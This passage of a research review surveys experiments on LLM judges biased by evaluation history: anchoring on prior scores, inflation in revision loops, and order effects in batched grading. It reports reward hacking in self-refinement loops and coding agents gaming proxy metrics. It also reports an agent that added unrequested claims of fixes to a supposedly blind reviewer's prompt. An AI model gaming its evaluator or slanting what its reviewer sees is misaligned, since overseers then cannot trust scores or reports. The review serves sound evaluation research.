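Seven of the eight intervals lie below zero, though those for Gemma and Llama-3.3-70B are only just below it, and the effect on these two models is very small. The rise in acceptance for Llama-3.1-8B could be due to chance. Larger models were not consistently more resistant, since the smallest Llama shifted most and the middle-sized one least. Temperature made little difference.

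The judges rank differently in each column. Llama-3.2-3B has the largest Cohen's d because its scores vary little, which makes a shift of a quarter of a point relatively large. But few of its scores crossed the pass mark, whereas Claude's acceptance rate fell by more than 20 percentage points. The change in acceptance rate matters most to a developer who uses a judge to accept or reject work, and it depends on how much of that work scores close to the pass mark.

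The upper limit of the scale does not account for the drop in scores, though it may have enlarged the drop for some answers. A score near 5 has more room to fall than to rise, so anything that disturbed the judges' scoring might have lowered their averages. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore looked at the 60 combinations of judge and task in which the average without history was at least 3.0 and below 4.5. The score fell in 50 of them, and the average drop across all 60 was 0.23 points.

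The effect was weakest in code review, at −0.05 points, compared with −0.28 in creative writing, −0.32 in summarisation and −0.34 in factual questions. The marking criteria do not explain this, because code review and summarisation shared the same ones. Perhaps code reviews are easier to check against something definite. Judges can still be misled about code, however. In the experiment by Moon and colleagues, the comment "correct code" made judges accept many more faulty programs. The low figure is a reason for caution about applying the other results to coding agents, but it comes from only five code-review tasks and is little evidence that such agents are safe from the bias.

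### A pull towards the number or a penalty for failing

These averages fit two explanations. The judge may be anchoring, meaning it starts from the old score and adjusts too little. Or it may take any failing score as a sign of weak work and deduct about the same amount regardless of the number. Either would lower scores here, because every old score was a fail, but only anchoring would make an old score of 1.0 lower the new score more than an old score of 3.9 does.

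Kapetanovic and colleagues looked for this difference in GPT-4.1's output probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or digit) before it produces one. The researchers recorded these probabilities at the point where the score begins for one piece of creative writing, chosen because it showed a strong effect. Without history, the digit 5 had a probability of 93% and 4 had 7%. With the full history, 4 had nearly 100%, and it made almost no difference whether the old score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. The average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36. The presence of a failing record seems to trigger a penalty.

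The flat response is weaker evidence than it appears. Once the digit 4 has all the probability, it cannot gain any more, and a score that begins with 4 can be anything from 4.0 to 4.9. The average of 4.36 shows that GPT-4.1 was using decimals, which could have shifted toward the old score without changing the first digit. The same probe on three Llama models adds little evidence, because the smallest showed only a faint version of the pattern and the other two hardly reacted to the history.

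On a summarisation task, GPT-4.1's score did follow the number. It averaged 4.25 without history and 3.82 with it, and each extra point in the old score raised the new score by 0.27. If b is the score without history, a the old score and w the weight the judge gives it, simple anchoring predicts a new score of

y = b + w(a − b)

The four old scores averaged 2.475. With b = 4.245 and w = 0.267, the formula gives 3.77, close to the 3.82 that the researchers measured. A pull towards the old score is therefore enough to explain the whole fall. A straight line fitted to the results gives a new score of about 3.4 after an old score of 1.0, and about 4.2, close to the score without history, after an old score of 3.9. A fixed penalty would have lowered both new scores by the same amount.

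GPT-4.1 seems to have anchored on the old score for one text and may have applied something closer to a fixed penalty on another. Two texts are too few to show which response is more typical. The experiment included no old scores above the pass mark, which would have raised the new score if the judges were anchoring. It also had no unrelated number in the same position, which would have shown whether the judges were responding to a score or to any number.

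### High numbers as well as low ones

Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, tested high scores as well as low ones. They used 98 research outputs in the allied health professions that specialists had already scored from 1 to 4. Three models reviewed each output with each of the four possible scores in the prompt as a "guide score". Higher guide scores went with higher final scores (a correlation of 0.32), so the judges' scores depended on which number they were shown, and seeing a number did not simply make them harsher.

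The final score matched the guide in 31.9% of cases. A judge that ignored the guide would match it in 25%, because one of the four values always equals the score it would have given without the guide. Direct copying was therefore rare, and the guide had a moderate influence on the score.

Preiss and Yang also supplied the specialists' own score as the guide, which tests whether a correct earlier score helps. Accuracy rose in all seven combinations of model and prompt, by 6 to 20 percentage points. In the combination they examined most closely, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 31 of 68 scores that had been too low and 38 of 82 that had been too high, which suggests that the guide worked about equally well in both directions. Yet accuracy in that combination rose only from 49% to 55%, so about 51 of the 144 scores that had been right became wrong, although the prompt contained the right answer. Many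 of the corrections were probably random variation too. The rise from 64% to 84% for the much larger Llama-3.1-405B is harder to explain that way.

The written reviews changed along with the scores. When Llama-3.1-8B raised a low score to the correct one, its review usually mentioned more strengths and fewer weaknesses than before. A developer who reads the review to check the score would find support for it, whether the guide was right or wrong.

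An evaluation history may also include the number of faults the previous judge found. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 short essay passages with known language errors. The prompts gave an exact error count for each passage that was either two too high or two too low, a difference of four. Two GPT models and two Claude models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, changed their reported counts by 3.3 to 3.7 between the two prompts. Two Gemini models changed theirs by 0.2 or less, but they reported too few errors regardless of the prompt. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only one when given no number. When told there were six, it reported the same one and invented five more.

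Yang points out that the models may have been following an instruction, since the prompt presented the number as a fact and told them to find that many errors. A prior score puts less pressure on the judge, so its effect is probably smaller. The study also shows that a correct number can make a judge look more accurate than it is. On a scale from 0 to 1, telling the models the true count improved the agreement between their counts and the true ones by 0.22, but improved the accuracy of their corrections by only 0.04. Two rounds of review that report the same number of faults may therefore have found different ones.

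### Unrelated numbers

Researchers suspected anchoring in LLM judges before anyone tested the effect of showing them an earlier score. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 rate news summaries for four qualities in one reply. Its scores for coherence and factual consistency correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.32 for human experts. A general impression of each summary could produce this correlation without any anchoring. But when GPT-3.5 rated coherence last instead of first, its agreement with the experts dropped slightly, from 0.40 to 0.37, so the scores it had already written may have distorted its coherence rating.

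Experiments on factual estimates are better controlled, though estimating a quantity is a different task from judging work. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) placed a sentence about a slot machine before each of 100 questions. The machine had stopped on a low number, a high number, or a string of X's of the same length. Compared with the X's, low numbers lowered the answers of all four Qwen and Llama models and high numbers raised them. Low numbers shifted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers by 14% of the range of possible answers, and high numbers shifted them by 20%. The corresponding shifts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were 6% and 2%. Kapetanovic's judges included versions of these two models, and Qwen's scores also moved while Llama's hardly did. This agreement suggests that susceptibility may carry over from estimates to grades, but two models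 are too few to establish this.

Owusu and colleagues also traced the effect inside the models and found that high and low numbers acted through largely the same connections. If an old score works this way, a high one should raise a judge's score about as readily as a low one reduces it.

Related numbers affect models more than unrelated ones. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) either asked models whether the answer was higher or lower than some value before asking for an estimate, or mentioned an irrelevant number such as a slot machine result. They counted a question as anchored if the number had a clear and statistically significant effect. For GPT-4o, 37% of questions were anchored with a related number and 13% with an irrelevant one. The comparison is rough because the two tests measured the effect differently, but most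 of the stronger models showed the same pattern. An old score is closer to a related number, since it is offered as an answer to the same question the judge faces.

All of Kapetanovic's judges are older than the leading models of late 2026, and there is little evidence on newer ones. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked several recent models for factual estimates and showed them numbers that were either 1.5 times the true answer or the true answer divided by 1.5. The effect was measured with an index that is 0 if the number had no effect and 1 if the estimate moved as far as the number did. When the prompt described the numbers as random, the index was small for GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but about 0.95 for the small model Qwen3-8B.

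This is encouraging, but GPT-6.1-sol already knew many of the answers, so a misleading number could have little effect. A judge can't have memorized the correct grade for an agent's new report, and judges are often unsure even about facts. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026), judges gave correct answers a high rating 97.5% of the time when they had the right answer for comparison, but only 73.3% of the time when they did not. Six judges also rated the same final answers with and without invented statements from six named people. The model that wrote the answers had seen these statements too. Including them raised some judges' ratings and lowered others', so a developer can't assume that a new judge will react to history as the last one did.

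### Wrong labels in a compliance system

Kapetanovic and colleagues, who work at the messaging company Infobip, repeated their test on data from a system that checks messaging campaigns. People had labelled 441 messages as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older model, Llama-3-8B, had classified 219 of them correctly and 222 incorrectly. GPT-4.1 then classified the messages again.

GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the 222 errors when given no history and 23.0% when told only that this was a revision. When the prompt also contained the original wrong label and an attempt number, it corrected 11.3%, and the share of messages on which it repeated the old mistake rose from 66% to 82%. Mentioning the revision alone made no visible difference here, so the old label was very probably responsible for the drop in corrections.

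For the 219 messages that Llama had classified correctly, the researchers chose one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy dropped from 76.3% without an earlier verdict to 68.5% with the wrong one. Of the 167 messages it had originally classified correctly, it switched to the wrong label shown on 17 (10.2%).

This result helps to separate assimilation from a penalty for failing. GPT-4.1 labelled 17 fewer messages correctly when shown the history, and gave 16 more the wrong label that appeared in the prompt. The other wrong label gained only one. At least for categories, the judge followed the content of the earlier verdict, because a judge that had only become more suspicious or more erratic should have spread its new errors over both wrong labels.

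When GPT-4.1 was not shown Llama's labels, it classified 215 of the 441 messages correctly, slightly fewer than Llama's 219, so Llama's label was worth taking seriously. But GPT-4.1 also made the same mistake on two-thirds of the messages Llama got wrong. Because the two judges share so many errors, their agreement is weak evidence that a label is correct, and the earlier label deserves less weight than its accuracy suggests.

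Every label in the experiment was also wrong, so the figures measure the harm an incorrect history can do but not the benefit a correct one would have had in the same system, where about half of the old labels were right. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) suggests that the benefit might be smaller than the harm. Models in that study answered a question, saw six invented answers attributed to others, and then answered again. Wrong answers misled them more readily than correct ones helped. But when Brown and colleagues attached notes to agent runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed true notes more often than false ones, so whether the harm exceeds the benefit may depend on how well the judge can check the claim.

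### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

Developers often try to correct a bias by adding an instruction to the prompt. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two such instructions with GPT-4.1 on the summarisation task in which new scores had clearly shifted towards the earlier ones. One required the judge to analyse the answer criterion by criterion before scoring it. The other told it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision details. The last column gives the rise in the new score for each extra point in the old one.

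| Instruction | Without history | With history | Change | Rise per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

Asking GPT-4.1 to analyze step by step made the bias worse. The total fall grew by almost half, and the new score followed the earlier score nearly twice as closely. However, the reasoning was rather weak. The instruction lengthened GPT-4.1's output by only 51 tokens, a few dozen words, which left little space to analyze several criteria carefully. The required output also listed the score before the reasons, so if GPT-4.1 wrote them in that order, most of its analysis came too late to affect the score.

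Reasoning seems to reduce anchoring in some settings without removing it. Huang and colleagues found that two models trained to reason at length, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, were anchored on 22% and 25% of questions, the lowest shares among eleven models. But DeepSeek-R1 was also one of Kapetanovic's judges, and its scores still fell by 0.27 points.

After the warning, GPT-4.1's score for the summary no longer depended on how high the old score was, but it was still nearly half a point lower whenever there was a history. The warning had apparently replaced anchoring on the old score with a fixed penalty. A developer who compared only the results for high and low prior scores would miss this penalty and conclude that the warning had worked.

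The warning also raised GPT-4.1's scores when there was no history. With both the warning and the history, the summary averaged 4.04, just above the pass mark and only 0.2 points below its original score. That might be good enough in a workflow where every item has a history. But a team that grades a first version without history and a revision with it, using the same warning both times, would still underestimate the improvement by almost half a point.

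The warning worked better on the compliance data.

| Instruction | Errors corrected: without history | Errors corrected: with history | Accuracy on the other messages: without history | Accuracy on the other messages: with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 11.3% | 76.3% | 68.5% |
| Step-by-step analysis | 36.9% | 22.5% | 68.0% | 62.6% |
| Warning | 29.7% | 22.5% | 74.4% | 74.4% |

On the messages that Llama had classified correctly, the warning removed the average loss of accuracy, although the 95% interval includes losses of up to 5 percentage points. With the plain prompt, 10.2% of correct verdicts changed to the wrong label shown, compared with 4.3% with the warning. With step-by-step analysis, 13.4% changed, but the difference from the plain prompt could easily be due to chance.

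The warning was less effective on Llama's own errors, where GPT-4.1 still lost about a quarter of its corrections when it saw the old label. GPT-4.1 tended to make the same errors even without seeing the old label, whereas the labels in the other group were random and often implausible. A warning may be enough to make a judge ignore an implausible verdict but not a plausible one, and earlier rounds of grading normally produce plausible verdicts.

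Other remedies have had similarly uneven results. When Huang and colleagues told two models to set a standard for the answer before giving it, the share of anchored questions fell from 35% to 25% for Llama-3.1-8B but stayed at about 40% for Qwen2.5-7B. Asking the models to think carefully slightly increased the share for both. Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one. This cut the effect of random numbers on Qwen3-8B from 0.95 to 0.34 on the index, but raised it from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b, a larger model.

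## LLM judges that see earlier drafts in a revision loop

In a revision loop, an author model rewrites each draft using the judge's advice, and the judge scores the result with the earlier rounds still in its context. The drafts change and the history is real, whereas the experiments on prior scores used unchanged text and mostly invented scores. If the score rises from 6 to 8, the work may have improved by two points, but the judge may also have scored it higher because it was a revision, or the author model may have adapted to what this judge rewards. The judge's scores alone cannot show which of these happened.

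### Essays revised five times

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested such a loop with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. Reward hacking means raising a measured score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. The experiment started with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of the model acted as judge and another as author, both using the same marking criteria. Neither was told that the other was a language model. The judge scored grammar, depth, detail and style from 1 to 10, added an overall score and suggested improvements. The author then rewrote the essay. Five rounds produced six versions of each essay, including the original.

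Pan and colleagues also collected two sets of blind scores. One came from an identical judge that saw one essay at a time and did not influence the rewriting. The other came from a team of 23 people with a background in the humanities. Three of them scored each essay, and nobody received two drafts of the same essay.

With GPT-3.5, the history-aware judge, which saw earlier rounds, scored the original essays much as the human graders did but scored the revised ones much higher than they did. In the last round, the human scores fell while this judge's scores held steady. The blind judge, which did not see earlier rounds, stayed close to the human graders. The human scores kept rising along with the history-aware judge's only for grammar and punctuation. For the other criteria, they stopped rising after one round or fell towards the end. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and the human scores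 for its later essays were rising.

Kapetanovic and colleagues found the opposite effect in their experiment, where a failing earlier score lowered the new one. In Pan's loop, the early rise in scores looks like contrast, because the judge placed the new draft further above the old one than it deserved. The last round looks more like assimilation, because the score held steady while the essays got worse.

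### A biased judge or an author that pleases it

The blind judge helps to separate the two possible causes of the inflation. For any draft, let H be the history-aware judge's score, B the blind judge's score and M the average human score. Then

H − M = (H − B) + (B − M)

The first bracket compares two judges that differ only in whether they see the history, so it measures the history's effect on the score. The second measures how much the model overrates the text itself. If H = 8, B = 7 and M = 6.5, the history accounts for 1.0 of the 1.5 points of inflation. If the author had discovered phrases that GPT-3.5 overrates in any essay, using them would raise both B and H, because the blind judge is the same model with the same criteria.

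For GPT-3.5, most of the gap was in the first bracket, which suggests that the history affected the judge. This also counts against one of Pan and colleagues' explanations, that the author and the judge are susceptible to the same shortcuts because they are the same model. The blind judge should have been susceptible to them too.

The author may still have contributed, because the history includes the judge's own advice. An author that adds sensory detail exactly as the judge requested may get a higher score from a judge that can see its earlier request than from a blind judge. Pan and colleagues tested the role of shared history by varying how many earlier rounds each model could see.

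| Rounds the author saw | Rounds the judge saw | Gap between history-aware judge and humans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Clear |
| 3 | 3 | Larger |
| 1 | 3 | Not significant |
| 3 | 1 | Not significant |

Whether the judge and author shared the same context affected the scores more than the context's length did. Giving the judge a long history produced no clear gap in the third row, and neither did a well-informed author in the fourth. Pan and colleagues suggest that two models reading the same conversation come to misread the criteria in the same way. But each row rests on 23 original essays, so a gap may exist even where the result is not statistically significant. The judge that guided the author also always saw at least one earlier round. A cleaner experiment would use a judge that sees no earlier rounds to guide the revisions, and add the history only when scoring the finished essays.

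### Comparing versions with their order hidden

Another way to check for inflation is to ask which of two versions is better without revealing which came first. In *MARGEN*, Koshkin, Dai and colleagues (2025) did this for a system that writes market research reports from sales data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet played every role. The reviewer scored clarity and layout from 1 to 10, and its prompt included its own earlier reviews and the writer's replies about what it had changed. These replies were not always good evidence of a repair. For example, when the reviewer asked for a larger figure, the writer sometimes only increased the figure's resolution.

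The first versions averaged about 7 for clarity and 8 for layout, and every report reached a perfect 10 on both within four versions. Koshkin and colleagues worried that the reviewer might be raising its scores only because it expected each revision to be better, a form of refinement-aware bias. So they had the model compare versions of the same report without telling it which round each came from. Over 20 reports, it consistently preferred the later version.

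This is good evidence that the revisions made changes the model rates favorably. It does not show that the scores rose by the right amount, because a comparison gives only the direction of a change. Suppose three versions deserve 7.0, 7.3 and 7.5, and the reviewer gives them 7, 9 and 10. A perfect blind judge would still prefer the later version every time. The system's other results show some sign of inflation. When the model scored the 20 final reports individually, with no review history, the scores ranged from 6.5 to 8.25. But those scores covered broader aspects of quality, so they are not directly comparable with the perfect scores for clarity and layout.

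The same model wrote, reviewed and compared the reports, so the judge probably had the same preferences as the writer. Early versions were often too brief, and a model that favours longer text would prefer later ones partly for their length. Human scores correlated at 0.6 with the model's comparisons of the final versions of 20 different reports, but this does not show whether people would have preferred a later version of the same report to an earlier one.

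A blind comparison can also miss a real improvement. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise faulty answers both with and without a user's complaint. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two revisions in random order without seeing the complaint. The table shows how often it preferred the revision based on the complaint when only that revision had fixed the fault.

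| Source of the fault | Small model revised | Larger model revised |
|---|---|---|
| Planted by the researchers | 80.9% | 54.6% |
| Found in real conversations | 54% | 34% |

The 34% figure counts ties as misses, so the judge did not necessarily choose the uncorrected answer in the other 66% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro also decided, in a separate step, which revisions fixed the fault, and its decisions on the real conversations agreed poorly with those of human annotators. The results for planted faults are more reliable but still show that a strong judge can overlook a correction. A judge that knows the complaint can look for the fix, much as a peer reviewer can use the reviews of an earlier version. The gains in a revision loop may therefore be real even if a hidden-order check finds no improvement.

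### Rising scores from a reviewer without history

Scores can rise from one round to the next even if the reviewer sees only the latest draft. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference in which language models wrote, revised and reviewed papers. Papers that averaged below 6 out of 10 went back for revision. After one revision, the average score rose from 5.79 to 6.09 for 22 papers written by models, and from 5.66 to 6.02 for 35 papers written by people. In each round, three simulated reviewers first scored the manuscript on its content alone, so knowledge of earlier drafts should not explain the gains.

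Chance probably explains some of these gains. Papers went back for revision because they had scored badly, and some of those low scores were bad luck, so the average would tend to rise in a second review even if nobody changed a word. If half the variation in scores were noise, this would add about 0.21 points for the models' papers and 0.14 for the human ones. Style may explain more. When Li and colleagues had a model reword 40% of a set of human papers without changing their content, the average rose from 5.69 to 5.94.

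Human annotators then checked whether the models' revisions of the 22 papers addressed the reviewers' criticisms. They set aside 56 issues that no change to the text could resolve and found improvement in 81 of the remaining 174 (47%). Li and colleagues take this as support for the higher scores. It shows that revision helped, but only 35% of all 230 issues improved. The annotators compared the relevant passages instead of whole papers, so their verdicts don't establish whether the papers deserved 0.3 points more.

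A loop that repeats until the work passes can also let bad work through by chance. Suppose a paper deserves to fail but has a one-in-five chance of passing each review. If the reviews are independent, it will pass at least one of five 67% of the time, even if the reviewer is blind to earlier drafts and the author changes nothing.

Researchers can estimate how much an author gains from the judge's advice by having another author revise without it. *Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026) did this with patent applications for nine inventions. A separate LLM judge scored each draft five times. Over four rounds, a fast model with little reasoning improved from 5.43 to 6.71 when it received the judge's reports, and to 6.33 when it was only asked to improve the draft. The same model with more reasoning improved from 6.26 to 7.18 with the reports and to 6.73 without them.

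General revision therefore produced 70% of the fast model's gain and about half of the other model's. The rest came from the judge's reports, which may have improved the patent applications or only made them suit the judge better. A patent attorney also scored 22 matched drafts. The judge's overall scores averaged 1.85 points higher than the attorney's, though the two sets correlated fairly well (0.72). A constant difference would cancel out when comparing rounds. For the strength of the legal claims, however, the correlation was only 0.10, so a higher score from the judge is weak evidence that an attorney would find the claims stronger.

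### Research and coding agents

Some research agents now run new experiments between drafts, so their revisions can improve the evidence as well as the writing. In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had an agent revise 30 machine-learning papers, most of them rejected, over five rounds. The agent kept every earlier draft and review, while the reviewer saw only the current manuscript. A second AI reviewer, whose comments the agent never saw, also scored each version, and both reviewers' scores rose.

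This design prevents the bias that comes from seeing the revision history, and it makes it unlikely that the agent merely learned one reviewer's habits. The two reviewers may still share preferences that people don't have, since both reviewers' scores correlate only moderately with human ratings. The agent resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in the execution of the research but only 2 of 18 in the underlying ideas. The second figure is low partly because the rules required the agent to keep the paper's central contribution and to record a weakness as unresolved if fixing it would require a different contribution.

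*HLER*, a system that writes economics papers, provides weaker evidence because the scores come from its own reviewer. According to *HLER* (2026), the average score over 12 runs rose from 4.8 to 5.9 after the first revision and to 6.3 for the final drafts. Clarity rose by 2.1 points, but novelty rose by only 0.3. If the reviewer had raised every score because it expected revisions to be better, novelty should have risen more, so expectation alone is unlikely to explain the gains. But the same pattern could appear if the writing model had learned to polish its prose for this reviewer.

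Coding agents can learn to raise their scores without improving on the real task, even when no judge sees earlier drafts. *SpecBench* (2026) reproduces an earlier study in which agents repeatedly optimised code against a proxy for the real task. The share of cases with gains on the proxy but none on the real task rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Rising scores in a long revision loop alone therefore don't show that seeing earlier drafts has biased the judge.

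In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) tested a judge that could see its own past verdicts. An agent edited a website to attract more sign-ups from simulated users, in three runs of six rounds each. The judge, a stronger model, also saw the files and the latest changes, but not the number of sign-ups. Of the changes it accepted, 44% reduced sign-ups, and it rejected 38% of the changes that increased them. These percentages are very rough because the counts, inferred from the published rates, are only 4 of 9 accepted changes and 3 of 8 real improvements.

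The history is probably not the main cause of these errors. In a second task, the agent had to meet five requirements that the judge could check in the files. In an early trial of this task, 17% of the changes the judge accepted were useless. Park and Choi then stopped cutting off part of the judge's input and added the list of changes and past verdicts, after which the judge accepted no useless changes. The history may have helped, but restoring the missing text could also explain the improvement.

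Seeing an earlier review may make a reviewer less accurate without making it more lenient. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 planted errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts. When it reviewed the work in a fresh context, it found an average of 1.4 errors and raised 3.1 false alarms per piece. When it reviewed the work a second time in the conversation that had produced it, with the first review visible, it found 1.1 errors and raised 4.4 false alarms. A single review in that conversation did about as well as the fresh one, so repeating the review seems to haveaused the drop in accuracy. However, the fresh and repeated reviews also differed in language, and in one of the three runs they performed equally well. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song cites another of his experiments, in which repeated review rounds increased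 false alarms by 62% without finding more errors.

A reviewer that is meant to be blind may also receive the history. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, examined records of a system in which a main agent sends documents to a separate reviewer. The main agent was instructed to pass on only the document's location and its stage in the project. In 39 of 81 recorded prompts, it added text of its own, such as summaries of earlier findings and claims that it had fixed them. Abdo and Brom did not test whether these additions changed the reviews. The reviewer was hardly lenient overall, as only 5 of its 111 available reports found no defects. But its independence depended on the main agent following an instruction that the software did not enforce.

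## LLM judges whose own verdicts stay in the conversation

A judge in a revision loop sees earlier drafts of the same work. Many judges also see their own recent verdicts on other work, because developers often grade a whole set of items in one prompt or conversation. If the set includes two versions of an agent's report, the judge grades the second with its verdict on the first still in its context.

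Most studies of this situation used unrelated items, such as different research proposals or pieces of code. Their results may not apply to successive versions of one agent, where a verdict on version 1 is some evidence about version 2.

### Why developers grade items together

The main reason to grade items in batches is cost, because every request to a judge has to include the grading instructions, which can be much longer than the work itself. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives the input tokens per item as S/k + L for a batch of k items and S + L for separate prompts, where S is the number of tokens in the instructions and L the number in each item. With 2,000 tokens of instructions, 300 per item and 25 items, batching reduces the input from 2,300 tokens per item to 380.

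Developers can get most of this saving without grouping items. Some providers store the opening of a prompt and charge a fraction c of the normal price to reuse it. A separate prompt then costs as much as cS + L tokens at the normal price, or 500 tokens in the example if c is 0.1. A long conversation with one item per turn costs more, because the model has to process all the earlier items again as well as the instructions.

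Some developers group items so that the judge can compare each one with the rest. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, liken this to a grant panel that reads a whole set of proposals in one session.

Changing which items a model judges together changes many of its verdicts. Xie and Alanwar gave five small open models (4 to 9 billion parameters) 2,000 social media comments to check for harm and 2,000 short student answers to grade, in random batches of 25. Reshuffling the items into new batches changed 11–22% of decisions, while trivial changes such as rewording the instructions changed at most 8.4%. The models agreed with human labels about as well as when they graded each item alone, so a developer who checked only accuracy would probably not notice the effect of batching. On an easier task, telling favourable from unfavourable reviews, new batches changed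 only 3–4% of decisions.

### Histories of mostly "yes" or mostly "no"

Reshuffling shows that verdicts depend on the rest of the batch, but it doesn't show which way they move. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, controlled the earlier verdicts directly. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each of 63 test items appeared alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers of the same type. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Temkit wrote them in advance, made them all correct and presented them in the conversation as the model's own. The experiment collected 84,088 responses.

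Temkit concludes that conversation history pulls verdicts towards the majority of the earlier ones, by about five percentage points on average. The project's code repository, chutapp's *AMEL*, lists "Assimilation, not contrast" among its findings. The published definitions and results point the other way. Temkit measures the effect with a bias score:

bias score = P(target answer with history) − P(target answer without history)

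The target is "no" when the history is mostly "no" or evenly split, and "yes" when it is mostly "yes". So after a lopsided history, a positive score means the verdict moved towards the majority. The average scores, converted into changes in the share of "yes" verdicts, are as follows.

| Earlier verdicts | Target | Average bias score | Change in "yes" verdicts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
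| Mostly "no" | "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 |
| Evenly split | "no" | −0.101 | +10.1 |
| Mostly "yes" | "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 |

Every kind of history made "yes" more common, by about nine points on average, and a mostly-"no" history had the largest effect. The five-point figure is the mean of the three scores (−0.054), which combines changes in "no" with changes in "yes".

Temkit's reading would be correct if the score had always measured the change in the share of "yes" verdicts, but two other results rule this out. First, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five borderline comments ten times out of ten with no history and accepted them ten times out of ten after a mostly-"no" history. Temkit lists their scores as −1.00, which fits the published definition. Second, on the code questions, GPT-4.1 Nano gave "yes" an average probability of only 13% without history, so the share of "yes" could not have fallen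 by 30 points, yet the score after 50 evenly split verdicts was −0.30. When Temkit measured the probability of "yes" directly, it rose after both kinds of lopsided history.

The largest effect is therefore that the models approved more often after any series of verdicts, which is neither assimilation nor contrast. They also showed some contrast, as "yes" rose six points more after mostly-"no" histories than after mostly-"yes" ones. The contrast was stronger for borderline items, where Temkit's regression implies that "yes" rose by about 21 points after a mostly-"no" history, 16 after an even one and 4 after a mostly-"yes" one.

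The length of the conversation explains only part of the general rise. When Temkit replaced 50 evenly split verdicts with 50 general knowledge questions, GPT-4.1 Nano's shift on the code items shrank from 30 points to 5, and Llama 3.2 3B's shrank from 45 to 18. It is less clear whether the models became more lenient or only more inclined to answer "yes". Temkit also asked whether the code should be rejected, which makes "yes" the harsh answer, but reports only the relative size of the shifts in that test, not their direction.

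History influenced models more on items where their verdicts varied without it. The average bias score was −0.135 for the items on which a model was least certain and −0.041 for those it always answered the same way. Across all conditions, history changed a model's most common verdict in 15.3% of cases, and in 29% of code review cases. A developer probably most needs a reliable judge in these cases.

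Between 5 and 50 turns, longer histories had no more effect than shorter ones. Temkit also reports that five mostly-"no" turns had the same effect wherever they appeared in a 50-turn conversation, and concludes that any five are enough to cause the shift. The experiment does not show that those five turns mattered at all, because the other 45 were evenly split, and an evenly split history produced a shift of about the same size by itself.

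### Contrast between neighbouring verdicts

Li and Ding found clearer evidence of contrast when judges produced their own verdicts. Three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, each accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Each prompt contained all 30 proposals, and the judge gave its verdicts one after another. Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance, a difference of 6.4 points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9).

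As with the diving scores, even an independent judge would show a small gap, because the proposals left to follow an accepted one are slightly weaker on average. With 30 proposals, this can produce a gap of at most 1/29, or 3.4 percentage points. The whole interval lies above that limit, so Gemini's verdicts show contrast.

Li and Ding also fitted a model that allows for the quality of each proposal. In its simplest form, the probability of acceptance is

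P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), with z = θ + βy + γf + u

Here θ is the proposal's quality, y is 1 if the judge accepted the previous proposal and 0 if it rejected it, f is 1 for the first proposal in the batch and 0 for the rest, and u is the judge's general leniency in that batch. In the lag term, βy, the coefficient β was negative for all three judges, which means that accepting one proposal made a judge less likely to accept the next.

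For Gemini, β was −0.529, so a proposal with a 70% chance of acceptance after a rejection would have a 58% chance after an acceptance. This drop is larger than the raw 6.4 points, partly because the raw figure includes proposals that Gemini almost always accepted or almost always rejected, and some generous batches in which acceptances tend to follow one another. For Claude Haiku 4.5, β was −1.055, which would reduce a 70% chance to 45%. Claude's verdicts also depended, more weakly, on the two proposals before the previous one.

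The first position in a batch can matter even more. Li and Ding's fitted model for Claude implies that, given six equally good proposals, Claude would accept the first 91% of the time and the second only 42% of the time. For Gemini, the figures were 66% and 70%. If a developer always placed version 1 first and version 2 second, a judge like Claude could make version 2 look much worse even if both were equally good. Shuffling the order would spread this advantage evenly, but Li and Ding show that averages over shuffled orders can still mislead when a developer compares two groups of items.

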